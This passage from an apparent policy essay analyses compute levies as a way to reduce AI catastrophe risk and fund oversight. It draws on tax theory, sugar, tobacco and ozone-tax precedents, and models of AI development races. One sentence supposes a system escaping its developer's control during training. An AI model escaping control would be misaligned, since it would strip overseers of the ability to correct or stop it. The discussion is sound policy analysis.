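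For some compute, it is unclear whether the rate should be positive or negative. In Gan's racing model, slowing down helps because safety knowledge accumulates in the meantime. Without that learning, delay only prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous, and the corrective rate on capabilities research, considering danger alone, would be negative. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk of disaster when AGI arrives, depending on whether the number of companies is above or below a critical level.

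*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) offers a base other than compute. Its formula is

*T* = *R* × *M*,

where *R* is an AI system's revenue and *M*, between 0 and 1, is its misalignment, meaning how far it steers the future away from what humanity wants. A perfectly aligned system would pay nothing, and a completely misaligned one would lose all its revenue. This base is closer to the harm than operations are. But *M* is as hard to measure as the probability of catastrophe, and a model still in training has no revenue to tax.

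### The case against taxing steel

Many economists would reject a compute tax whatever its rate. Korinek and Lockwood compare it to taxing steel during the industrial revolution, applying a theorem that Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. Suppose a government needs revenue and can tax final goods at whatever rates it likes. Under the theorem's conditions, it should not tax the inputs businesses use to make those goods, because doing so pushes businesses into costlier ways of producing the same thing.

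For example, a drug company might be able to screen a batch of compounds with $100 of computing or $110 of laboratory work. It chooses computing until a 20 percent compute tax raises that cost to $120, then switches to the laboratory. The treasury collects nothing, and the economy spends $10 more for the same result. A tax on the finished medicine could have raised money without changing how the company screens compounds.

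Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, accept taxes on AI services that consumers buy but would exempt businesses that buy them. They treat compute as capital, like a machine tool, and consider a tax on it suitable mainly for a hypothetical later economy in which AI systems own most capital and reinvest the proceeds for their own purposes. Even then, they would exempt AI development, which a corrective levy would tax.

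The economist Brian Albrecht makes the same argument in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* and adds others. Medical imaging, weather forecasting and fraud detection all use compute, so taxing it raises costs throughout the economy. Albrecht also cites the Chamley–Judd result, which holds that in the long run a government should not tax capital at all. Investors can take capital elsewhere, leaving workers with less equipment and lower wages. The waste a tax causes grows with the square of its rate, so a 20 percent tax wastes about four times as much as a 10 percent tax.

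ITIF is most concerned about growth. Official projections put US productivity growth at 1.4 percent a year from 2025 to 2035, compared with rates that often exceeded 3 percent in the 1960s, and ITIF expects much of any recovery to come from AI. It also predicts that a tax would send data centres to countries such as Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates without slowing AI worldwide. Reason Foundation objects to treating computing as a vice because AI, unlike smoking, helps people develop medicines and solve engineering problems.

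### Does the objection cover inputs that do harm?

The theorem assumes that the price of an input covers its full cost to society. If $100 of computing also caused $15 of harm to other people, its full cost would be $115, more than the $110 of laboratory work. A $15 tax would lead the drug company to choose the laboratory work. This is the usual argument for taxing coal, which is also an input to production.

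Korinek and Lockwood do not dispute this. A footnote in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* limits the analysis to taxes that raise revenue and excludes those that make developers pay for social harms or existential risks. They list taxing activities that harm others as a standard lesson of tax theory, and say it can make the economy more efficient but raises only limited revenue. They also cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that justifies taxing some inputs to steer innovation towards technology that complements workers.

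The steel comparison is therefore an argument against a compute levy meant to fund general government, but not against a corrective levy set at the right rate. If the harm in the example were $5, computing would cost society $105 and still be the better method. The 20 percent tax would drive the company away from it, and the economists' complaint would be correct. An advocate of a corrective rate needs evidence about the size of the harm, the number missing from the training-run example.

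The reply also applies only to the compute that does the harm. Suppose a tenth of all compute does harm equal to its price and the rest does none. The right tax on the harmful tenth is 100 percent. If the law can set only one rate for all compute, the best rate is 10 percent, which removes only a tenth of the waste the harm causes. This assumes that all users respond to price in the same way and that waste grows with the square of the gap between the actual tax and the right one. A general tax on chips would work roughly like this single rate. A tax on frontier training would do much better, and it would spare the hospitals and weather forecasters the critics have in mind.

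A stronger argument, from Albrecht, is that compute may benefit people who do not pay for it. Chipmakers' experience can lower costs for later buyers, and AI may lead to inventions whose value its developers never capture. If these external benefits exceed the external harm, the corrective rate is below zero and the government should subsidise compute. Albrecht offers this as a possibility and is sceptical of arguments from external effects in either direction. Only benefits that nobody pays for would reduce the corrective rate, and most of the benefits that Reason lists are paid for. When a hospital buys an AI tool that helps its patients, for example, the price already reflects much of the benefit, and the hospital can weigh that benefit against a tax.

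Relocation would also lower the best tax rate for a country acting alone, because a catastrophe is just as bad if it starts in another country. If 40 percent of the compute that a tax discouraged at home moved abroad and was equally dangerous there, each unit removed at home would prevent only 60 percent of its harm, and the best rate would be correspondingly lower.

Bayesian Investor's *compute tax* (2026) accepts Albrecht's point that the economic cost would be significant, but defends the tax as a source of revenue in an emergency, when other taxes already raise nearly all they can and the government still faces a debt spiral. This argument would apply even if AI were perfectly safe.

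### What economic models recommend instead

Economists who model the regulation of dangerous technology have mostly asked how quickly society should adopt it. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models many industries that can adopt a productive new technology while society gradually learns how dangerous it is. In the model, it is best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the damage would be large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption, because there is more to lose.

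In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a technology too quickly when they ignore part of the damage it causes. Regulation that treats every industry alike helps in the model but generally cannot restore the best outcome. A compute levy is this kind of regulation because it charges a film studio and a weapons laboratory the same for an hour of chip time. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports Acemoglu and Lensman's tentative conclusion that a tax on machine learning, combined with limits on its use in particular sectors, could produce the best results.

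Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, are more doubtful about taxes. Their model has one developer, who is more optimistic about the risks than society is, and a regulator who cannot observe the developer's beliefs. The developer can release an algorithm to everyone or test it on a small group first.

A tax on harm that has already happened fails because the developer thinks it is unlikely to have to pay. Suppose releasing a model would earn $50 million but might do $1 billion of harm. Society puts the chance of harm at 10 percent, so the expected harm is $100 million and the release should not go ahead. The developer puts the chance at 1 percent, so it expects to pay $10 million in tax and releases the model. The regulator could correct for this by making the tax ten times larger, but only if it knew the developer's estimate.

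A tax on expected harm also fails in the model. An optimistic developer expects test results to lower society's estimate of the risk, and therefore the later tax, so it still makes the wrong choice about testing. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast this with Gans's result that a corrective tax set in advance reaches the best outcome in a model without these hidden differences of belief.

Their result is a weaker objection to a compute levy than to a tax on harm. A developer owes the levy when it uses the chips, however safe it thinks its model is, and if the rate is fixed for several years, it can't bet on a later estimate. But the regulator still doesn't know the true risk, and people still disagree about it, so optimistic developers can lobby the legislature for a lower rate.

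Guerreiro and colleagues recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow a full release or require a test on a limited group. After a test, it uses the results to approve the algorithm or withdraw it. In their model, this achieves the best outcome without anyone needing to know the developer's beliefs. Financial regulators have used similar trials since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, and Anthropic voluntarily took a similar approach when it restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, however, harm grows with the number of users and ends when the algorithm is withdrawn. Neither would be true of a system that escaped its developer's control during training.

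## What happens to the revenue if the tax works?

A corrective tax works by reducing the taxed activity, which is also the source of its revenue. Gordon and Patel, writing for the Tax Policy Center in August 2026, argue that slowing AI and raising revenue "pull in opposite directions". They think a tax that raises substantial revenue can probably do little to slow AI, and that the base of a compute tax would shrink anyway as developers learned to train models more efficiently.

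Gordon and Patel judge revenue by whether it would change the path of the US national debt, which official projections show rising from 101 percent of GDP to 175 percent by 2056. Even in the most favourable AI scenario they cite, the debt reaches about 126 percent. No plausible compute levy would raise enough to prevent that increase, but an overseer the size of the IAEA needs only about $500 million a year. For sums between those two, how much raising money conflicts with reducing risk depends on how strongly developers respond to the higher price of compute.

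### How revenue changes with the rate

Suppose a levy at rate *t* raises the price of compute by that fraction, so that a rate of 1, or 100 percent, doubles it. If the elasticity *e* is the same at every price, use falls to (1 + *t*)⁻ᵉ of its old level. As a share of what developers spent before the levy,

revenue = *t* × (1 + *t*)⁻ᵉ.

A higher rate collects more from each unit of compute but leaves fewer units to charge. Revenue rises with the rate as long as 1 + *t* is greater than *e* × *t*. When *e* is 1 or less, that is always true. When *e* is above 1, revenue peaks at

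*t* = 1 ÷ (*e* − 1),

and any higher rate brings in less. The table gives revenue as a percentage of the old spending.

| Elasticity | 10% rate | 50% rate | 100% rate | 300% rate | Rate that raises most | Use left at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 41% | 71% | 150% | No peak | – |
| 1 | 9.1% | 33% | 50% | 75% | No peak | – |
| 2 | 8.3% | 22% | 25% | 19% | 100% | 25% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 15% | 12.5% | 4.7% | 50% | 30% |

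With an elasticity of 2, revenue peaks at a tax rate of 100 percent. At that rate, the levy collects 25 percent of the old base and cuts developers' compute use by three quarters, which contradicts the claim that a lucrative tax can do little to slow AI. In this model, revenue does not peak until the tax has cut use by at least 63 percent, whatever the elasticity. The conflict Gordon and Patel describe arises only at rates above the peak. At a rate of 300 percent, use falls to 6 percent of its old level and revenue falls to 19 percent of the old base.

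The calculation's weak point is its assumption that elasticity stays constant. At an elasticity of 0.5 and a rate of 300 percent, a developer that had been spending $10 billion on compute would buy $5 billion worth and pay $15 billion in tax, doubling its total bill. Its investors might well refuse to fund that, and compute use would then fall more than the formula predicts. A high rate also gives developers reason to seek untaxed methods or places that wouldn't be worth the effort at 10 percent. Revenue therefore probably peaks at some rate, even if developers hardly react to a low one, but nobody has observed developers paying rates high enough to show where the peak is.

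An oversight charge avoids the problem almost entirely. Even at an elasticity of 3, the highest in the table, a 0.1 percent levy on $100 billion of spending would raise $99.7 million instead of $100 million.

### When compute keeps growing

The table compares use with and without a levy at a single moment, but AI companies keep adding compute. If use grows 2.5-fold a year, a tax base that the levy cuts in half returns to its old size in about nine months, and one cut to a quarter does so in about 18 months.

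With a 100 percent levy, an elasticity of 1 and steady chip prices, developers would use half as much compute as they would without the levy. If untaxed use grew from 100 units now to 250 in a year and 625 in two years, taxed use would grow from 50 to 125 to 313, and revenue would grow 2.5-fold each year. If the levy also slowed growth in use to 1.5-fold a year, developers would use 113 units after two years, less than a fifth of the untaxed 625, but revenue would still have more than doubled.

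Rising receipts are therefore not evidence that a tax has failed to slow the growth of compute use. To judge that, a government must estimate how much compute developers would have used without the tax. Growth also protects the revenue only while it lasts. If AI investment slumped, any erosion of the revenue that growth had hidden would become visible.

Published revenue projections can leave out changes in electricity use. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that Rep. Andrea Salinas projects revenue of $1.76 billion a year from her bill to tax large data centres one cent per kilowatt-hour. That implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which is also Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate of what US data centres used in 2023. If the projection relies on that estimate, it allows for neither growth since 2023 nor any response to the tax.

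### When chips get cheaper

A levy can be a percentage of spending or a fixed sum per operation. As the price of computing falls, the percentage levy collects less per operation, while the fixed sum stays the same. Suppose a unit of computing costs $1 today, its price drops by 40 percent a year, and both levies start at 20 cents.

| Year | Price before tax | 20% of spending | Fixed charge | Fixed charge as a share of the price |
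|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | 20 cents | 20 cents | 20% |
| 1 | $0.60 | 12 cents | 20 cents | 33% |
| 2 | $0.36 | 7 cents | 20 cents | 56% |
| 3 | $0.22 | 4 cents | 20 cents | 93% |

As the price of compute falls, the fixed charge reduces use by more, even if the law doesn't change. At an elasticity of 0.5, it holds use 9 percent below the untaxed level at the start and 28 percent below it after three years. The percentage levy holds use 9 percent below the untaxed level throughout, but the tax on each operation falls by almost four fifths. If each operation does as much harm as before, the percentage levy becomes too low to correct for that harm.

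A petrol duty set in pence per litre becomes lighter each year as most prices rise, unless the government raises it. A fixed charge per operation would instead become heavier as computing gets cheaper, even if the legislature did nothing, and after enough years it could exceed the rate that raises the most revenue.

A percentage levy is easier to budget with because its revenue follows the industry's spending. If the number of operations grew 2.5-fold a year while the price per operation fell by 40 percent, spending and revenue would grow 1.5-fold. Better training methods would shrink either tax base, operations or spending, only if developers didn't use the savings for larger runs.

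### Makers who cut the sugar first

The revenue forecast for Britain's soft drinks levy fell by more than half before the levy took effect. The government announced the levy in March 2016 and introduced it in April 2018, charging 18 pence a litre on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres and 24 pence on those with 8 grams or more. Ministers originally expected it to raise £520 million in its first year. By March 2018, the Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official fiscal forecaster, had cut that to £240 million, as its *Economic and fiscal outlook* for that month explains.

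Drinks makers had used the two years to change their recipes. AG Barr cut the sugar in its best-known drink, Irn-Bru, from 10.3 grams to 4.7, just under the threshold, and Coca-Cola expected about 60 percent of its British range to escape the levy, according to BeverageDaily's *Shortfall in soft drinks levy attributed to ‘aggressive’ reformulation* (2018). The chancellor had told Parliament a year earlier that he was "delighted to announce a reduction in the expected yield of a tax", The Herald reported.

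Sugar sold in soft drinks fell by 35 percent between 2015 and 2019, while total sales of soft drinks rose by 15 percent, according to the Institute for Government's *Sugar tax*. New recipes account for 83 percent of the fall in calories that researchers attribute to the sugar levy, and shoppers switching drinks account for the rest. The industry kept growing while the part of it that was taxable shrank, and the same could happen in AI.

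Some of the shortfall arose because officials had greatly overestimated the tax base, not because recipes changed. New data revealed the error, and the OBR lowered its forecast in November 2017. A finance ministry could easily make the same mistake about compute, since few companies publish how much they use.

After the early rush, revenue became fairly stable. The levy raised £355 million in 2022–23, £338 million the next year and £327 million in 2024–25, according to HMRC's *Soft Drinks Industry Levy statistics commentary 2026* (2026). In 2024–25, 98 percent of the tax due came from the higher band. Hardly any drinks remain in the middle band, because a maker willing to cut some sugar usually goes below 5 grams to avoid the levy entirely. A compute levy with a size threshold would give developers a similar reason to keep training runs just below the threshold.

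Advance notice helped here because makers used it to remove the harm, but it can also bring the taxed activity forward. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) reports the tax authority's estimate that British investors moved £5.8 billion of tax liabilities forward by selling assets before an expected rise in capital gains tax in the autumn of 2024. Developers with two years' notice of a tax on chip purchases could stockpile chips, which would speed up the race in the meantime. A levy on the use of chips would give them less reason to stockpile, because they would still owe the tax when they ran the chips.

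### A higher rate on a shrinking base

The United States began taxing chemicals that destroy the ozone layer in 1990. *26 USC 4681*, as published by OpenJurist, sets the tax on each pound at a base amount multiplied by the chemical's ozone-depletion factor. A chemical that does ten times the damage is therefore taxed ten times as much. No measure of compute can match a tax to harm this closely. The tax was meant to hasten the end of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and air conditioners, but it also raised $360 million in its first year, according to the Institute for Local Self-Reliance.

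By 1993 revenue had roughly doubled. Sara Boroshok, an economist who compiled the figures for the Internal Revenue Service, reports that the ozone tax made up 43.8 percent of the $1.7 billion in federal environmental excise taxes that year, or about $745 million before refunds. Congress had raised the base amount from $1.37 a pound to $3.35, an increase of 145 percent. Revenue grew by a smaller percentage than the rate, even though Congress had also added to the list of taxed chemicals, so use of the original chemicals had probably fallen.

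Companies could switch to substitutes such as HCFCs, which do much less damage to the ozone layer, as Boroshok notes in a later article. An international treaty, the Montreal Protocol, required American companies to stop making CFCs for most uses at the end of 1995, and the tax lost most of its base. The case shows that a government can collect more money from an activity while ending it, but not how much of the decline the tax caused, because companies were also preparing for the ban.

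### Falling revenue from tobacco

Revenue from British tobacco duty has been shrinking for longer. Governments have raised the rate on cigarettes faster than inflation in most years since 2010. The OBR expected revenue to grow, but it fell in cash terms after 2011–12, according to the OBR's *Tobacco duties*. Since November 2022 the OBR has cut its forecast for 2027–28 by £2.7 billion. It attributes the cut to smokers buying cigarettes abroad again after the pandemic, many switching to vapes, and others moving to heated tobacco, which is taxed at a lower rate. It now expects revenue to fall from about £7 billion in 2026–27 to £6 billion in 2031–32.

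Only part of that decline reflects less harm to health, because some smokers quit or switch to vapes while others buy the same cigarettes in Spain.

Australia's tobacco excise is a starker example of the danger. It raised A$16.3 billion in 2019–20, according to AAP's *Budget takes $8.2b hit thanks to black market tobacco*. Shteyman reports in *Up in smoke* that in May 2026 the government expected only A$4.1 billion for 2025–26, A$1.3 billion less than it had forecast five months earlier. Revenue had been falling since 2019 while the rate rose, as happens when a tax is raised past the rate that brings in the most revenue.

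In Australia, a legal packet of cigarettes can cost A$50 and an illegal one as little as A$15. The government's illicit tobacco commissioner estimated that up to 60 percent of cigarettes sold there were illegal, AAP reports. The lost revenue therefore greatly overstates any fall in smoking. Officials still cannot predict how buyers will respond to a change in the tax rate. Australia's Parliamentary Budget Office (2026) calls its main assumptions "highly uncertain", especially those about the illegal market.

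The equivalent for a compute levy would be developers training the same models on chips the tax office didn't know about. Revenue would fall but the danger would remain, and a government that judged the levy by its receipts could mistake evasion for success.

### Can a corrective tax pay twice?

Some economists have hoped that a corrective tax would bring a "double dividend" by reducing harm and raising revenue to cut taxes that discourage useful activities, such as income tax, which discourages work. If both gains were real, a compute levy might be worth having even if nobody could agree on how dangerous AI is.

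The Norwegian economist Agnar Sandmo worked out in 1975 how to tax a harmful product when the government also needs revenue and its other taxes do some economic damage. The best rate has two parts:

tax = (1 − *w*) × revenue part + *w* × external cost.

The revenue part is the tax the government would put on the product if it did no harm. This part is larger for products that people keep buying when the price rises. The weight *w* is the value of a dollar in private hands divided by its value to the government. If raising an extra dollar of tax costs the economy $1.25, *w* is 0.8, and an external cost of $100 adds $80 to the tax.

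Sandmo also found that the external cost belongs only in the tax on the product that causes it, so a government that can tax frontier compute directly should not add an AI-risk surcharge to data-centre land or electricity. Korinek and Lockwood use the Diamond–Mirrlees theorem to argue against taxing inputs. Under that theorem, a tax on compute that businesses buy would have only a corrective part and no revenue part.

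In 1994 the Dutch economists Lans Bovenberg and Ruud de Mooij showed why the second gain often disappears. A tax on polluting goods raises their prices, so wages buy less, much as they would under a higher income tax. Suppose a worker earns $100 and pays $20 in income tax. The government introduces a pollution tax that would cost the worker $5 on current purchases, and plans to cut income tax by $5.

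The worker then buys fewer polluting goods, so the new tax raises only $4, enough for a $4 cut in income tax. The two amounts cancel out, but the worker now buys substitutes that are more expensive or less satisfactory, a loss worth perhaps 50 cents. Work therefore pays slightly less than before, and if people respond by working less, income tax revenue falls too. The cleaner air may well be worth more than 50 cents, but it is the only gain. In Bovenberg and de Mooij's model, the best pollution tax is therefore lower than the full external cost of the pollution.

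In their model, wages are the only income. If developers paid part of a compute levy out of exceptional profits, workers would lose less and a second gain might remain. Gordon and Patel point out that a tax directly on a true windfall does not reduce the underlying investment, but they think windfalls are hard to capture in today's tax system and would rather strengthen taxes on capital income in general.

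Far more economists accept the more modest claim that using the revenue to cut a damaging tax does more for the economy than handing it out in equal payments. For a compute levy, the benefit would be small. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 20 percent levy on $100 billion of spending would raise about $18 billion, less than half a percent of US federal revenue.

### Who is harmed when revenue falls?

A finance ministry can usually cope with a shrinking tax. The British government had said the soft drinks levy would pay for school sport, but when the revenue forecast more than halved, it kept its spending plans and covered the difference from other revenue. The UK government's *Strengthening the Soft Drinks Industry Levy* sets out changes from January 2028 that will extend the levy to another 12 percent of soft drinks sold, according to the IFS, a London research institute. The announcement gave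 makers more than two years to change their recipes, so some of the new tax base may disappear too.

A government can also tax the substitute. Britain began taxing vapes in October 2026 and expects to raise £0.7 billion a year from them by 2031–32, which would partly offset the £1 billion fall in tobacco duty. The OBR forecasts that fuel duty will peak at £27 billion in 2028–29 and then fall by about £2.1 billion over three years as drivers switch to electric cars. A new duty on electric vehicles should raise just over £2 billion by then.

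Political decisions may reduce fuel duty revenue more than drivers' switch to electric cars. British governments have repeatedly promised to raise the duty but have not done so since 2011–12. If they kept the rate frozen until 2031–32, the Treasury would lose an average of £4 billion a year, nearly twice what it expects to lose because of electric cars.

An agency that depends on a compute levy can't tax something else if its revenue falls. Its costs depend mainly on how many developers, sites and models it has to inspect, and a 30 percent cut in computing operations wouldn't necessarily reduce any of those. An international agency is in an even worse position because it would have to persuade its member states to change the levy or make up the loss.

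Savings would help only if the fall in revenue were short or small. Australia's tobacco revenue dropped by about three quarters between 2019–20 and 2025–26. If an agency's income fell that far by equal amounts each year over six years, it would need savings of more than two and a half years' budget to maintain its spending. Its income would then be only a quarter of what it was before the fall.

Lawmakers can instead tie a levy to the need for revenue. Leddy reports that Rep. Greg Casar's bill to tax AI tokens would link the rate to unemployment. An apportioned fee similarly starts from the budget of the regulator it funds.

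When revenue falls because of evasion, the regulator also has more enforcement to do. The University of Sydney's *Tobacco excise revenue has tanked* (2025) reports that as Australia's tobacco excise revenue fell, the government committed A$188 million in one budget to fighting the illegal trade and a further A$156 million in the next. An AI inspectorate looking for undeclared data centres would face the same rising costs, and if the levy were its only income, each developer that hid would leave it with less money for the search.

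## Do racing developers become safer when compute costs more?

The revenue calculations above treated developers as a single buyer that uses less compute when the price rises. In a race, each developer also responds to its rivals, whose costs the levy raises too. The levy's effects on compute use and safety therefore depend on how developers compete and what they would have done with the compute they give up.

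### A contest with a tax

Suppose *n* equal companies compete for a prize worth *V*, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the compute they buy. Economists have used contests of this kind since Gordon Tullock wrote about them in 1980. If one company buys *x* units, all the companies together buy *X*, and a unit costs *c* with the tax included, then

expected profit = *V* × *x* ÷ *X* − *c* × *x*.

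One more unit raises the company's chance of winning by (*X* − *x*) ÷ *X*². The company keeps buying until that gain is worth only what the unit costs:

*V* × (*X* − *x*) ÷ *X*² = *c*.

Equal companies buy equal amounts, so *x* = *X* ÷ *n*. Substituting this and rearranging gives the total they spend:

*c* × *X* = *V* × (*n* − 1) ÷ *n*.

The formula for spending does not include the tax rate, so five companies competing for a $100 billion prize spend $80 billion in total with or without a levy. With a 25 percent levy, $64 billion of that pays for compute and $16 billion goes to the government, so the companies use 20 percent less compute. Each company still has a one-in-five chance of winning, worth $20 billion, and still expects a profit of $4 billion after subtracting the $16 billion it spends.

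This result is good for a government that wants to raise money. Revenue depends on the size of the prize and the number of companies, so a percentage levy collects the same amount even if chips become cheaper. In the terms used earlier, the elasticity is exactly 1 at every price.

This result is less encouraging for a government that wants to end the race, because the levy doesn't weaken the motive to race. An extra dollar of spending improves a company's chance of winning by as much as it did before. If the prize grows by a quarter, the companies buy as much compute as they did without the levy. The model also leaves out danger, so it can't show whether 20 percent less compute would make anyone safer.

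### When the same compute also buys safety

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, put the danger into the contest. Each developer buys compute at a given price and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which helps to prevent a disaster. Write *P* for the compute it spends on performance and *S* for the compute it spends on safety. Then

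performance = *B* × *P*ᵝ

odds of a safe outcome = *A* × *S*ᵅ ÷ performanceᶿ.

*A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The other three parameters are elasticities:

- β (beta) is the percentage by which performance rises when the developer spends 1 percent more compute on it.
- α (alpha) is the percentage by which the odds of safety rise when the developer spends 1 percent more compute on safety.
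- θ (theta) is the percentage by which those odds fall when performance rises by 1 percent. A high θ means that stronger systems are much harder to make safe.

A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version of the model, every developer has its own chance of causing a disaster, whoever wins. If none does, the winner gets a prize, which Jensen and colleagues set at 1. If any developer does, nobody gets the prize and each developer loses a further amount *d*. So

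expected payoff = chance of no disaster × chance of winning − chance of disaster × *d* − cost of compute.

Jensen and colleagues then look for a set of choices that no developer would want to change, given what the others are doing. Their first claim is that, when developers are identical, a higher compute price makes a safe outcome more likely if and only if

θ > α ÷ β.

Multiplying both kinds of compute, *S* and *P*, by the same number *k* multiplies the odds of safety by *k*^(α − θβ). If θβ is larger than α, using more of both makes a developer less safe, because the added performance reduces safety more than the added safety work increases it. A price rise then makes developers safer, because they use less of both. If θβ is smaller than α, a price rise makes them less safe.

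This example sets α = β = 0.5, so quadrupling the compute doubles the result in either kind of work, and the dividing line is θ = 1. If a 25 percent levy cuts compute by 20 percent, as in the simple contest, and developers keep dividing it in the same proportions, the odds of a safe outcome rise by about 6 percent when θ = 1.5 and fall by about 5 percent when θ = 0.5.

The effect on the probability of disaster is small. The table starts with a developer that has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and assumes throughout that compute falls as it does in the simple contest.

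| Levy | Compute left | Chance of disaster if θ = 0.5 | If θ = 1 | If θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 25% | 80% | 10.5% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100% | 50% | 11.7% | 10% | 8.5% |
| 300% | 25% | 13.6% | 10% | 7.3% |

Even these figures overstate the change, because developers would not keep splitting compute between safety and performance in the same proportions. In the model, a developer whose system has become safer gains less from further safety work, so it moves some compute back to performance. Gan finds the same response in a different racing model. If safety research became 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would drop from 75 to 63 percent if developers kept the same pace, but they race faster, so it drops only to 66 percent.

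The case for a levy as a safety measure depends heavily on θ, and there is little evidence about its value. Jensen and colleagues cite research from 2022 in which language models trained to be harmless improved with size about as much as models trained to be helpful. They also point out that θ can be low, or even negative, where customers insist on safety, as buyers of self-driving cars do. In both cases cheaper compute might make products safer. But both involve damage that makers and customers can see and learn from, such as a chatbot's harmful answer or a car crash. People who worry about losing control of AI expect that danger to grow with capability, which implies a high θ, and customers can't check for the danger before buying.

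The claims also come from a computer search, not a proof. Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many combinations of parameters and accepted a claim if it held in all of them. In most of the cases, two developers each choose once, so neither can react to the other's progress.

### A different price for each developer

Governments and cloud companies can also charge developers different prices. Jensen and colleagues give Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI as one example. They find that making compute cheap enough for a single developer can bring the chance of a safe outcome arbitrarily close to certainty. Its rivals become practically unable to compete, so the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and spend its cheap compute on safety.

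If developers face equal compute prices, a small subsidy to one of them reduces safety unless θ is low, for the same reason that a general price cut does. Safety improves only once the discount is large enough to decide who wins the race. Exempting one company from a levy, such as a national champion, changes relative prices in the same way, so a partial exemption could leave everyone worse off than a full levy or no levy.

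A government that helps the more cautious of two companies often reduces safety if the companies differ only somewhat in how hard they think safety is. If they differ in how much they would lose in a disaster, it is in many cases better to help the one with less to lose. The reckless company cuts corners when it falls behind, and the cautious company's extra care may not make up for that.

The model does not let developers enter or leave the race, which matters a great deal for a levy. Jensen and colleagues say it probably gives a poor account of cases where some developers would rather produce nothing, and a high levy would create such cases.

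### What the first race models left out

The literature on AI races began without any prices. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, each team has a capability that chance assigns to it, anywhere from 0 to a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, the highest score wins, and the winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. "Enmity", *e*, measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When nobody knows anyone's capability, each team chooses

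safety = μ ÷ (*e* × *n*),

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If *e* falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution and the chance with five falls to 60 percent. A levy that every team pays would change neither μ nor *e*. In this model it could help only by changing the number of teams.

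Han, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, study penalties for unsafe work. In their model, developers either follow safety precautions or skip them to move faster, and over time they copy whichever approach brings greater benefits. Other developers can penalise the unsafe ones, which slows down both sides. They might, for example, report misconduct or refuse to share knowledge.

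Suppose unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. If skipping every precaution carries less than a 33 percent risk of disaster, the group does better on average by taking the risk. Above 78 percent, developers choose safety without any pressure. Penalties are useful between those figures, where safety is better for the group but individual developers gain by rushing. Below 33 percent, very effective penalties suppress useful innovation, while rewards for safe developers do not. Han and colleagues therefore consider rewards the safer choice when the risk is unknown.

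That advice doesn't carry over well to catastrophes. In this model, a disaster wipes out the risk-taker's own gains and harms nobody else, so a 30 percent risk can look acceptable. The more useful lesson for a levy is that when the prize is large, only the risk and the relative speed of safe and unsafe developers matter. A flat charge on compute would slow both groups and leave the unsafe ones 1.5 times as fast. To act as a penalty, the levy would have to charge unsafe developers more, which means the tax office would first have to identify them.

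### When would rivals stop?

Models from 2025 and 2026 deal with how far developers go before they stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. Further progress raises a company's profits but brings a risk of disaster that would end both companies' profits. As long as another step raises profits by a larger percentage than it adds to the risk of disaster, each company prefers to continue, whatever its rival does. Once the added risk is larger, each prefers to stop, provided the other stops too.

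The model doesn't include a price for compute, but one is easy to add. Suppose a company's future profits are worth $1 trillion. Another month of development would raise them by 3 percent, or $30 billion, but carries a 2 percent chance of losing everything, which costs the company $20 billion on average. The company therefore expects to gain $10 billion by continuing, and will do so unless the levy for that month is higher. If five companies equally split the $100 billion a year used earlier, each spends about $1.7 billion a month on compute, so the levy would need a rate of about 600 percent to stop this one. If the monthly risk were 2.9 percent, the expected gain would be only $1 billion, and a rate of about 60 percent would be enough. A levy therefore has the most influence on a developer that is already close to stopping.

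Beyond that point, the difficulty is trust. Fudenberg and Koh show that if each company can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time the risk exceeds the gain. If they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain. Even a low levy could help, because collecting it requires measuring each company's compute, and a sharp fall in a company's payments would be evidence that it had stopped. The tax office would have to publish the figures quickly, so annual returns would be of little use. But faster information can backfire when the companies only partly trust each other, because each may wait for the other to stop first.

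Knowing a rival's ability is different from knowing that the rival has stopped. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams usually take more risks when they know how capable everyone is, because a team that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to hurry.

Several newer models also explain why a burden that falls on everyone can fail to slow a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), as in Gan's model, each player ignores its rival's losses from a catastrophe and so moves too early. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), which builds on such a model, notes that the expected loss from a disaster does not affect when a player rushes to deploy first. The leader and the follower suffer the same loss, so it cancels out when a player compares the two positions. A levy would cancel out in the same way if both paid the same amount.

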